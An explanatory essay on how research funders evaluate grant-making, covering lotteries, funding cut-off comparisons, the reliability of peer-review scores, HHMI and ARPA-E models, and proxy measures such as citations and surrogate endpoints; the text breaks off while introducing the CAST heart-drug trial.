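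The evaluators expected 1000 Ideas, a high-risk programme, to produce more very good and very bad results, and its researchers' citations did vary more. After adjusting for field, year and average trends, they found a standard deviation of 3.01 among researchers with 1000 Ideas grants and 2.45 among those with the fund's ordinary grants. They attribute the difference to the programme's funding conditions. However, the standard deviation was also higher among unsuccessful applicants to 1000 Ideas (2.97) than among unsuccessful applicants to the ordinary programme (2.52). That gap is not statistically significant, but it is about four-fifths as large as the gap between the funded groups. A simpler explanation is that 1000 Ideas attracts researchers whose citations vary a lot whether or not it funds them.

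Of the 56 awardees who answered a question about failure, 21 percent reported one, such as a main hypothesis that the data did not support. Excluding the 45 percent who were still working on their projects, the rate was nearly four in ten. *Funding high-risk research*, a later summary by Vingre, puts the share who missed their original aims at around a quarter. It is hard to say whether these figures are high for adventurous research, because the evaluators did not survey researchers with ordinary grants.

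In the survey, 56 percent of awardees also said their project would not have happened without the grant. As a rough check, 37 percent of unfunded applicants said they would drop the idea. Another third had applied again or would do so, and the rest would look for money elsewhere, often for a safer or smaller version of the project. The fund's records list €47.5 million in later grants linked to the programme, which cost €16.3 million. Researchers good enough to win one competition often win others, so the evaluators may overstate the programme's effect when they treat this as a threefold return. Comparing awardees' later grants with those of applicants who lost the draw would give a better estimate.

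### Whether reviewers can pick winners

A funder can't tell from any of these results whether its reviewers choose well. Everyone in a lottery pool has already passed the same review, so comparing winners with losers measures the effect of the grant on applicants the reviewers rated about equally. To test its reviewers, a funder would have to hold a lottery among applicants with a wide range of scores.

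Suppose a panel scores 200 proposals on a 10-point scale, and the funder then picks the winners at random from all of them. Applicants who scored 9 publish 12 papers if they win and 11 if they lose. Those who scored 5 publish 8 if they win and 4 if they lose. The panel was right about who would publish most, but the money added one paper for the 9s and four for the 5s. A funder that looked only at its winners would see that the 9s published more and conclude that it should fund them. It would have to compare winners with losers at each score to learn that the 5s were the better use of the money.

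Few funders would give weak proposals the same chance as strong ones, but a lottery can use unequal odds. A proposal scored 9 could have an 80 percent chance of funding and one scored 3 a 10 percent chance, as long as the funder records the odds and allows for them in the analysis. The Austrian programme could provide a narrower test, because proposals the jury chooses outright and those drawn by lot receive the same kind of grant. If the jury can tell which proposals will succeed, the ones it chooses should do better. The evaluation's estimates of what the grants achieved combine the two groups, so they don't show whether this happened.

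Another approach is to randomise the method of choosing. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through a possible trial for a British programme that funds studies of medical treatments. The funder would randomly assign middling proposals to either a lottery or its usual committee, and later compare how much patients had benefited from the two sets of funded studies. If the committee's choices benefited patients no more than the lottery's, its discussions would have added nothing for middling proposals.

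The obstacle is how long the trial would take. To detect an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations with 90 percent power, it would need 264 funded studies. If a fifth of proposals succeed, that requires 1,320 applications, which would take 7.3 years to process at 180 a year. (The example describes four panels with 60 applications each, which would make 240 a year and shorten this to 5.5 years.) The studies would then have to finish and their findings reach patients, so Stafford and colleagues expect the final results in about the seventeenth year at the earliest. Running the trial might cost only about £1 million, because the funder would pay for the grants anyway.

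Even this example is optimistic if a few studies provide most of the value. If one study in 100 produced all the benefit, 0.4 standard deviations would be about four times the average benefit per study. A trial of this size could then reliably detect the lottery's effect only if the lottery made the average study about five times as valuable.

Stafford and colleagues suggest cheaper designs for some questions. In what they call a shadow experiment, a funder makes its decisions as usual while a computer simulates thousands of lotteries among the same proposals. This shows how many women or first-time applicants a lottery would typically have funded, but not what the simulated winners would have discovered. Several funders could run larger trials together, but Merle Jacob, who reviewed the article, doubted that many funding decisions would benefit from the results. She said randomised trials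 are "a solution in search of a problem" until funders say what they want to improve.

### Objections to leaving it to chance

Many researchers think it is wrong to distribute public money by luck. In the New Zealand survey, 63 percent of respondents accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25 percent did not, but only 40 percent accepted one for other kinds of grant. Their own results probably influenced them. Among those who knew the outcome of their application, 78 percent of the winners approved, compared with 44 percent of those the panel had rejected. In Austria, 81 percent of awardees and 57 percent of unfunded applicants found the lottery acceptable for 1000 Ideas. Supporters reply that ordinary review already involves a lot of luck, because the result can depend on which reviewers read a proposal. Many of the people Vingre and colleagues interviewed made this argument. The Austrian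 fund, the FWF, plans to keep 1000 Ideas and the option of a draw if its budget for 2027 to 2029 allows.

The reply works only if the proposals in the pool are hard to tell apart. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when a funder draws from everything above a threshold, a clearly weaker proposal can beat a stronger one. This must happen fairly often at the British Academy, where 60 percent of applications pass the threshold. About half of the applicants surveyed in Austria associated the lottery with a greater risk of funding poor projects. 虎嗅网 reports a related objection from philosophers of science, who argue that a project's value depends partly on how it fits with existing methods and problems, which experts can take into account but a draw can't.

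Some funders respond by making the pool smaller. The Austrian jury funds its favourites before the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model to give each proposal a range of possible ranks. Only proposals whose range crosses the funding line are candidates for the lottery, and the panel can still reject them all. A smaller pool makes it less likely that a clearly better proposal will lose to a worse one. It also leaves fewer applicants to compare afterwards, and their scores are so similar that their later results are a very weak test of the reviewers' judgment.

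## Funding cut-offs and review scores compared with later results

Most funders rank applications rather than hold draws, and fund them in order until the money runs out. *NIH Peer Review*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, describes this process at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of life science. Panels of scientists score the proposals, and NIH converts the scores into percentiles, where a low number is good. Each NIH unit then funds projects in that order from its own budget. An applicant at the 15th percentile might win while one at the 16th loses, although the panel saw almost no difference between them. Economists compare applicants just on either side of the cut-off to estimate what a grant achieves.

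### How a cut-off comparison works

Suppose a funder scores applicants from 0 to 100 and funds everyone with at least 70 points. Each applicant would publish one paper for every ten points without a grant, and a grant adds one more. If the average winner has 85 points and the average loser 50, winners publish an average of 9.5 papers and losers 5. The grant accounts for one paper of that 4.5-paper difference, and the other 3.5 come from choosing stronger applicants. A funder that attributed the whole difference to its grants would overestimate their effect.

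Economists use a method called regression discontinuity to compare applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 70 points, applicants with 70 might publish 8 papers on average and those with 69 might publish 6.9. The analyst follows the trend on each side up to the cut-off and finds that the one-point difference in score accounts for 0.1 papers of the gap. The remaining difference of one paper is the effect of the grant. This works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody can move a favoured applicant across it.

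The estimate applies only to applicants near the funding cut-off. Everyone with 95 points won a grant, so the comparison can't show how many papers, if any, the grant added for them. A funder can use the estimate to help decide whether to make slightly more or fewer grants, but not to learn whether its highest-rated applicants needed the money.

### What the grants achieved

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren applied the method to NIH research grant applications from 1980 to 2000. NIH sometimes funds proposals out of score order, and rejected applicants can reapply, so clearing the cut-off raises the chance of a grant without guaranteeing one. Jacob and Lefgren therefore had to divide the effect of clearing the cut-off by the increase in the chance of a grant. If clearing it raises that chance by 50 percentage points and average output by half a paper, the grant itself adds about one paper.

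They found roughly that effect. A grant, which averaged $1.7 million, added one paper in five years, an increase of about 7 percent. The return may look poor partly because most of the researchers NIH turned down found money elsewhere, as Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*. As in New Zealand's lottery, the comparison group included researchers with other funding. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, found that a fellowship for young researchers also added about one paper in five years, which was a 20 percent increase because they published less to begin with.

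Grants to small energy companies had much larger effects. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners. Officials ranked the firms without knowing how many awards there would be, so they couldn't easily place a favoured firm just above the cut-off. A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's later citation-weighted patents by about 250 percent, its employment by 19 percent and its revenue by 15 percent. In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell estimated that a grant raised the chance of attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent.

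The benefits were greater for young firms, and the effect on patents shrank by about 20 percent with each award a firm had already won. A likely reason for the contrast with NIH is that a new company has fewer other sources of money than an established scientist.

Howell couldn't use the cut-off method for the second-stage grants of up to $1 million, because each competition had too few applicants. She instead compared winners with losers directly, which tends to overstate the grants' benefits, and still found no significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, she reports that almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and that those that did tended to be weaker firms.

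Gush and colleagues studied the Marsden Fund, New Zealand's leading fund for basic research. Its panels reject 71 to 84 percent of proposals after reading a single page, then rank the rest with the help of outside referees. The study covered 1,263 proposals that reached this second round between 2003 and 2008, of which 41 percent won grants. The researchers compared funded and unfunded teams both near the funding cut-off and across the whole ranking, adjusting the latter comparison for rank and earlier output. Funded teams published 6 to 15 percent more papers. Their citation-weighted output was 22 to 26 percent higher, an estimate that the published version, *The effect of public funding on research output* (2018), lowered to 11 to 22 percent.

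The average researcher in the study joined six proposals between 2000 and 2012 and won 1.2 grants. Many people on losing teams therefore had Marsden money from another proposal, which probably makes the grants look less useful than they were. The study team was more surprised to find no systematic evidence that second-round proposals ranked higher by the panels led to more publications or citations.

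### Whether reviewers' scores predict results

Gush and colleagues considered a study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) the most thorough they had found on this subject, and its results were more favourable to reviewers. Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. Without these adjustments, a panel could appear to predict success merely by favouring famous scientists.

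A score about 10 percentile points worse was still associated with 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. The association was stronger for the most cited 0.1 percent of papers, of which there were 22 percent fewer. Lefgren told Science News that reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and judged the scores to be much weaker predictors. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. If one grant with more citations than the median and one with fewer were picked at random, the more cited grant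 had the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants at percentile zero, the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

The two results are compatible. In Fang's analysis, each percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant at the 15th percentile had on average 96 fewer than one at the 5th. That gap is large compared with the 291 citations that the average grant earned in Li and Agha's data. But the standard deviation was 574, so citations varied far more among grants with the same score than the averages did between good and bad scores. A funder that makes thousands of grants can therefore gain a lot from using scores, even if they barely help predict how any one grant will turn out.

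Some of the 96 is probably unrelated to reviewers. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and NIH became more selective, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the best 20 percent of proposals and choose among them at random. If the most-cited papers matter most, this could lose a lot of value. Li and Agha found that grants near percentile zero produced about 0.05 more papers per grant in the most-cited 0.1 percent than grants near the 10th percentile, which is about the average for all grants. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, scores made almost no difference to the number of these papers, so choosing at random in that range would lose little. Both studies use citations to measure value, which is open to dispute.

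### What a study of funded grants misses

Reviewers may be much better at separating good proposals from bad ones than at ranking the good ones. Studying only funded grants misses most of the first skill because the bad proposals have already been rejected, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose the correlation between scores and later results across all applicants is 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Scores then explain 0.4², or 16 percent, of the variation in results. If scores and results both follow bell curves and the funder supports the top 20 percent, the correlation among funded projects is only 0.2 and scores explain 4 percent of the variation, even though the reviewers' skill is the same.

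In Fang's result, review scores explain 1 percent of the variation, which means a correlation of about 0.1 among the top fifth of applicants. Working backwards with the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.2 among all applicants. The estimate is rough because citations don't follow a bell curve. It suggests that looking only at funded grants roughly halves the correlation, but also that reviewers would be weak forecasters even if every proposal went ahead.

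Proposals funded despite poor scores make the scores look even less predictive, because these proposals are better than most others with similar scores. About 1 percent of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and these earned more citations than the trend predicted. NIH officials had presumably seen something in them that the panels missed. Programme directors at the energy agency studied in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) often believe they see merit that reviewers miss.

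Following rejected applicants helps only partly, since their later results reflect the lack of funding as well as the quality of their ideas. The Marsden study included unsuccessful applicants and adjusted for funding, but everyone in it had passed the first round. It can't show whether the panels were right about the one-page proposals they rejected in that round.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers also disagree about the same proposal. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess proposals from a set of 25 submitted to NIH. Slides published by NIH (2017) report the team's results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so different panels agreed about the same proposals no more than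 chance would produce.

Scoring was part of the trouble. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes the team's finding that reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that NIH had eventually funded all the proposals, so range restriction matters too.

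Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected a far larger sample of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has a reliability of:

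kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Research Council of Norway, *r* is 0.23 and the average application has about 3.5 reviews, which gives a reliability of about 0.5. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the four funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Replacing harsh or lenient reviewers wouldn't help much, because stable differences between reviewers explained only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

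Low agreement between reviewers limits how well their scores can predict later results. If two reviewers expect opposite results from the same proposal, at least one is wrong. In a large pool of reviewers, the average correlation between one reviewer's scores and any later result can't exceed the square root of *r*. With *r* at 0.23, the limit is about 0.48, and the average would reach it only if the qualities reviewers agree on were exactly the ones that determine success. An exceptional reviewer could exceed this limit, but the funder would need to be able to identify that reviewer.

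Reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework Programme for Research* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found high agreement among expert reviewers on proposals for European research fellowships and training. But reviewers can agree because they share a mistaken view, so even high agreement wouldn't prove that they can predict results.

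In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, programme chairs of the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, tested how consistently committees judge papers by sending 166 submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 percent. Each accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so random decisions would have produced disagreement on about 35 percent. Each committee rejected more than half the papers that the other accepted. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

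Cortes and Lawrence later looked up the citations of the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. The reviewers seem to have been better at spotting poor papers than at identifying the best. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for more than 80 percent of the weaker proposals but only about a third of the strongest.

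### Whether panels penalise risk

Reviewers might predict average results fairly well and still reject risky projects that later become major successes. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso recount how he put almost all his effort into it anyway. It worked, and the reviewers of his 1984 renewal were glad he had ignored the advice. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi believed his NIH funding would have ended if the project had failed.

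In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared renewal rates for the riskiest tenth of grants with those for the safest. Rates were 9.5 percentage points lower for grants with more extreme results, 11.1 points lower for work that disrupted its field, 6.9 points lower for scientists who had moved away from their earlier research, and 4.0 points lower for those whose topics stood out from their peers' topics. The gaps were larger for new investigators. Novelty, which the economists distinguish from risk, was associated with higher renewal rates.

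These measures are based on what each grant produced, so they can't fully separate a risky choice from a disappointing result. A panel that refused to renew a grant after several failures may have shown outcome bias or drawn a fair conclusion about the scientist. Public records also don't show who applied for renewal, and a scientist who had changed direction might have preferred to seek a new grant.

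Azoulay and Greenblatt think the true penalty is larger, because the riskiest proposals may never have won a first grant. In a 2023 Brookings paper, Azoulay proposed that NIH use its records of unfunded applications to check whether the penalty also applies to first-grant applications.

Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since many risky projects are bad ideas. The economists' evidence that the penalty is too large comes partly from patents. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often, as one would expect if those grants had passed a tougher test. But risky work might attract more patent citations however strict the panel was.

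*Peer review* (2022) reports an experiment that did not depend on how projects turned out. Reviewers read invented comments on proposals, and the researchers varied the risks and weaknesses the comments described. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did.

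## Comparing HHMI and DARPA-style funding with ordinary grants

People who think peer review is too cautious often propose changing who decides what gets funded and how long the money lasts. An ordinary grant, such as the standard one from NIH, pays for a particular proposal that other scientists have ranked, and now usually lasts about five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organisation that funds biomedical research, backs people instead. Candidates submit their record and a broad outline of their plans, and those it appoints are free to change direction. According to Nintil, a blog that covers how science is organised, HHMI renews more than 80 percent of appointments, and the median scientist keeps the funding for 16 years. Anyone who loses it gets two more years of funding to wind down.

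DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, relies on individual programme managers. DARPA's *Program Managers* describes how they conceive programmes, set milestones and oversee the work, typically for less than five years. They can ask outside experts for advice but don't have to follow it, and they can stop projects that aren't working.

### HHMI scientists and prize winners

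In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether HHMI's patient funding leads to better and more adventurous research. They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. Before their appointment, the HHMI scientists had already published, on average, 1.31 times as many papers as the prize winners and 2.28 times as many in the most-cited 1 percent. The economists made two adjustments for this difference.

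One method was to weight the controls so that, as a group, they resembled the HHMI scientists. Suppose half of the HHMI scientists had already published a paper in the top 1 percent, but only 20 of every 100 controls had. If each of those 20 counts four times, they make up 80 of a weighted total of 160, which is also half. To do this for many traits at once, researchers estimate each scientist's chance of appointment from their record, then give more weight to controls who had a higher chance.

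The other adjustment was difference-in-differences, the method from the British Academy study, applied here to ratios. Suppose the HHMI scientists published 2.5 times as many top papers after their appointment as before, while the weighted controls published 1.5 times as many over the same years. The estimated effect of the appointment is then 2.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.67, or about 67 percent more top papers. If the HHMI scientists' advantage over the controls would have grown without the appointment, this estimate would still be too high.

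In the economists' preferred estimates, HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than the controls, 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent, and 35 percent more flops. A flop is a paper that earned fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for when each was published.

These figures describe how both funders used to operate. The economists wrote that a typical NIH grant cycle lasted only three years, but Nintil points out that they pooled grants from 1960 to 2002 and that such short grants were uncommon by 2011. HHMI's advantage could be smaller now that NIH's grants last longer.

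### Whether HHMI's scientists were already better

Nintil suspects that the 96 percent is too high. The best HHMI scientist had 144 papers in the top 1 percent by the end of their career, and the best control had 38, even though there were five times as many controls. Weighting can make the strongest controls count for more, but it can't create a match for HHMI's best scientist if the control group has none.

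Weighting also works only on traits the economists could observe. HHMI interviews its finalists, and its jury looks for scientists who have moved beyond their mentors' ideas and had a major success of their own. Suppose two scientists have identical publication records, but one had a lucky result and the other has a string of good ideas still to test. A jury that talks to both might choose the second. Weighting can't distinguish the two, so the study would attribute to HHMI's money a difference that the jury had spotted beforehand.

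The unadjusted figures changed much less than the headline 96 percent. HHMI scientists had 2.28 times as many top papers as the controls before the appointment and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers, a rise of about 16 percent. Career totals include papers from before the appointment, which hides part of any change, but much of the 96 percent still seems to depend on the adjustments.

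The economists anticipated the objection that HHMI simply picks rising stars, and argued that rising stars shouldn't have more flops. They also found that the HHMI scientists' research topics changed more after appointment and were newer than the controls', and that a wider range of journals cited their work. These changes are harder to explain by talent alone, which makes it more likely that the appointment affected what people worked on. However, a jury that looks for independent thinkers may also choose people who were about to change direction.

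Even if the appointment did cause the improvement, the study can't separate the effect of tolerating early failure from the effects of money, time and prestige. The economists emphasised tolerance, and they did find that HHMI's first review was more lenient than its second. But HHMI also gives each scientist roughly $1 million a year and requires them to spend three-quarters of their time on research, and many hold NIH grants as well. Azoulay has said it isn't clear how far the model could expand beyond a small elite.

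### NIH's own laboratories

NIH funds some scientists in a similar way to HHMI. It spends about $5 billion a year on its own laboratories, where senior scientists don't apply for grants and an outside board reviews their work about every four years. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes of Health* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,594 of these in-house projects with 97,054 grants to universities and other institutions between 2009 and 2019.

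The outside grants cost less per paper and per citation than the in-house projects. But after the team adjusted for research topic and differences between investigators, the in-house projects cost less per citation in clinical articles, a measure closer to NIH's aim of improving health. The pattern was the same when the team matched each in-house project with the most similar outside grants. The more cost-effective option therefore depends on whether a study counts papers or clinical citations.

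Universities pay some of the costs of NIH-supported research, which makes grants look cheaper than they are. When Zheng and colleagues raised the grants' overhead costs by 30 percent to account for this, the grants' advantage on papers shrank but did not disappear. They also ruled out the idea that in-house projects influence clinical work merely because they study people more often, since the longest in-house projects studied people less often than the longest grant-funded projects.

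The researchers think the institutions' different incentives explain the results. But NIH can also hire scientists whose interests already match its goals, and the study did not test how much that contributed. As with HHMI, the scientists being compared may differ in ways their publication records don't show.

### Why the spread of results matters

A funder that takes more risks should expect more failures as well as more hits, so its average may look ordinary. Suppose two programmes' projects both average 100 on some scale, and a score above 130 counts as a breakthrough. Scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 in the cautious programme and 15 in the adventurous one. About 2.3 percent of the adventurous programme's projects would be breakthroughs, roughly 17 times the cautious programme's 0.13 percent. Even if the adventurous programme's average fell to 95, its breakthrough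 rate would still be about seven times as high.

Funders need to look at how many results are exceptionally good as well as at the average, because a breakthrough counts for little more than a routine success on the measures they have, such as the number of papers or whether a project led to a patent. If they could measure the true value of every project, the average would be enough, because it would include the enormous value of the breakthroughs. A wide spread of results doesn't by itself show that a funder did well, since backing hopeless projects could also produce one.

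In the HHMI figures, papers rose by 39 percent and flops by 35 percent, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. Papers in the top 1 percent rose by 96 percent, so their share rose by about 41 percent (1.96 ÷ 1.39). This is better for HHMI than if a larger share of hits had come with a larger share of flops. It also weakens the economists' reply to the rising-star objection, because a rising star who merely published more papers would have more flops too.

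A wider spread may also come from the people who apply, as it probably did in Austria's 1000 Ideas programme.

### Programme directors against reviewers

HHMI and DARPA take different approaches to a project that starts badly. Nintil discusses a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and others (2015) that supports something closer to DARPA's approach. In the model, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and soon ending those that don't show promise. Nintil objects that the model assumes a fixed supply of projects. Scientists who expect an early review may never propose the slow, difficult work that the funder wants.

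The best data on DARPA's approach come from ARPA-E, an agency the US Energy Department set up in 2009 on DARPA's model. Its programme directors usually serve for three years. They collect scores from outside reviewers but can recommend whichever proposals they like, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the directors' choices with those a strict ranking would have produced, using 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015.

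One battery programme, for example, received 74 proposals and funded nine. Under a strict ranking, those nine would have been the proposals with the highest average reviewer scores. Of 165 completed projects from all the programmes, 55 percent scored too low to have been funded this way. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69 percent, so they gave the reviewers some weight.

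When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that divided the reviewers. A proposal with scores of 2, 3 and 5 had a better chance than one with 3, 3 and 4. Directors seemed to care whether at least one reviewer was enthusiastic, and a low score from another reviewer did little harm. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" also did better than their scores predicted, although the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews.

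Directors may have made some of these choices with the whole portfolio in mind. They told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted several technical approaches within a programme. If the three highest-scoring proposals all rely on the same battery chemistry, they could all fail for the same reason, and a director might sensibly replace one with a lower-scoring proposal that uses another chemistry. Reviewers who see only a few proposals can't make that judgment.

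Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent short-term difference between the low-scoring projects and the others. They checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. The estimates are imprecise. Low-scoring projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects that at least one reviewer had scored badly were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. That was the clearest difference in 15 comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

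Directors picked both the high-scoring and the low-scoring projects, and nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals they turned down would have performed. We therefore can't conclude that the directors chose better than the reviewers. The two groups of projects could have done equally well because directors saw merit that reviewers had missed, or because neither directors nor reviewers could tell which projects would succeed.

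We can also learn little from these results about how much the projects' outcomes varied, because a project counted as a success if it had one publication, whether that was a minor paper or the start of a new kind of battery. Goldstein and Kearney also looked at highly cited papers and the amount of private investment and again found no clear difference, but the oldest projects had begun only six years earlier.

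### What the National Academies found

In *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used an earlier version of the same data. The committee suggested that the low-scoring projects the directors chose might eventually do as well on average as other projects, but with more big successes and more complete failures. Too few projects had finished for the committee to check this, and it recommended that later reviews do so.

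The committee also reported that ARPA-E's directors meet each team at least every quarter and rate its progress green, yellow or red. They often change the budget, schedule or milestones, but they ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6 percent. These figures suggest that ARPA-E ends projects less readily than the usual picture of DARPA-style funding implies, and that its directors mostly adjust projects that continue. The possibility of losing the money may still affect how teams behave.

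The National Academies committee compared ARPA-E with two other parts of the Energy Department. About 13 percent of ARPA-E's awards had led to at least one patent, compared with 2 percent at the Office of Science, which supports basic research, and 5 percent at the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy. ARPA-E's awards were also the most likely to lead to a publication, at 44 percent, compared with 27 percent at the Office of Science and 18 percent at the other office. After adjustment for the size and length of awards, however, ARPA-E published at the same rate as the Office of Science.

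These offices have different purposes, so the comparison can't show that programme directors are the reason for ARPA-E's patents. Patents are also only an early sign of progress towards the agency's goal of transforming the energy system. The committee did not expect such a transformation after six years. It noted that magnetic tape and magnetic disks each took more than 40 years to store more information per dollar than printed paper. Arati Prabhakar, then head of DARPA, told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency of this kind.

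### ARPA-E's start-ups

Start-ups offer a somewhat earlier test, because they need to find investors or customers within a few years. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E money in 2010 and compares them with 1,262 other clean-technology start-ups. The comparisons adjust for age, industry, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, and some include only companies that closely matched an ARPA-E winner on these traits.

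The winners later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies (confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2 times). They were not clearly better at raising venture capital, surviving, or being acquired or going public, but the sample was too small to rule out a large benefit. For venture capital, the interval ran from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much as similar companies raised.

ARPA-E's winners did much better than the companies it rejected, even though the agency had publicly encouraged the rejected companies in the study. The rejected companies raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as similar start-ups that hadn't applied. ARPA-E may attract companies with unusually risky or expensive plans, and its money may help the winners catch up. Or its directors may be good at recognising weak companies. Before the awards, 56 percent of the winners had already raised venture capital, compared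 with 18 percent of the rejected companies. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for that difference but could not adjust for everything the directors knew.

The patent result has the same problem. The agency's money and advice may have helped companies invent more, or its directors may have chosen companies that would have invented more anyway. ARPA-E also celebrates patents, so its staff may have encouraged companies to patent inventions that other companies would have kept secret. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that an ability to pick inventive companies would be valuable in itself. It would be for an investor who shares in the profits, but a public agency also needs to know whether the companies would have done the same work without its money. Goldstein has warned against copying the model everywhere, telling the University of Cambridge that agencies like ARPA-E have a specific mission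 and that there is no evidence the approach would work for funding science in general.

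## Citations and milestones as stand-ins for long-run value

The studies of ARPA-E, NIH and HHMI relied on patents, papers and citations because the results that matter most could be decades away. These proxies are useful only if a funder's efforts to raise them also raise long-run value. The best evidence on when that happens comes from medicine, where researchers can wait to see whether treatments that improved an early measure also reduced deaths.

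### When an early measure can replace the final one

A trial of a cancer drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure tumour shrinkage instead. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict condition for such a substitute. Among patients with the same amount of shrinkage, the death rate must not depend on which treatment they received. Prentice also required that shrinkage help predict the death rate.

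Suppose drug A shrinks tumours in 60 percent of patients and drug B in 40 percent. With either drug, 20 percent of the patients whose tumours shrink die within five years, and 60 percent of the others do. The overall death rate is 36 percent with drug A and 44 percent with drug B, so the drug that shrinks more tumours is also the better one. But if drug A is also toxic and kills another 10 in every 100 patients, whether or not their tumours shrink, its death rate rises to 46 percent and drug B becomes the better choice, even though drug A still shrinks more tumours. With each drug, patients whose tumours shrink are still more likely to survive, so a strong correlation between a proxy and the result doesn't guarantee that the proxy will identify the better option.

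A proxy can work for one comparison and fail for another. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease for comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing two cholesterol drugs. Similarly, citations might be a fair way to compare two grants for the same kind of work, but a poor way to compare an ordinary grant with one that changes what people work on.

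Finding a measure that meets the condition is difficult. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer, instead of deaths, to evaluate screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it have very little risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people who design trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

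### Heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

Heart attack survivors who have frequent early heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. Doctors ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. They first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and in 1,727 of them one of three drugs suppressed the early beats. They then randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to an active drug or a placebo.

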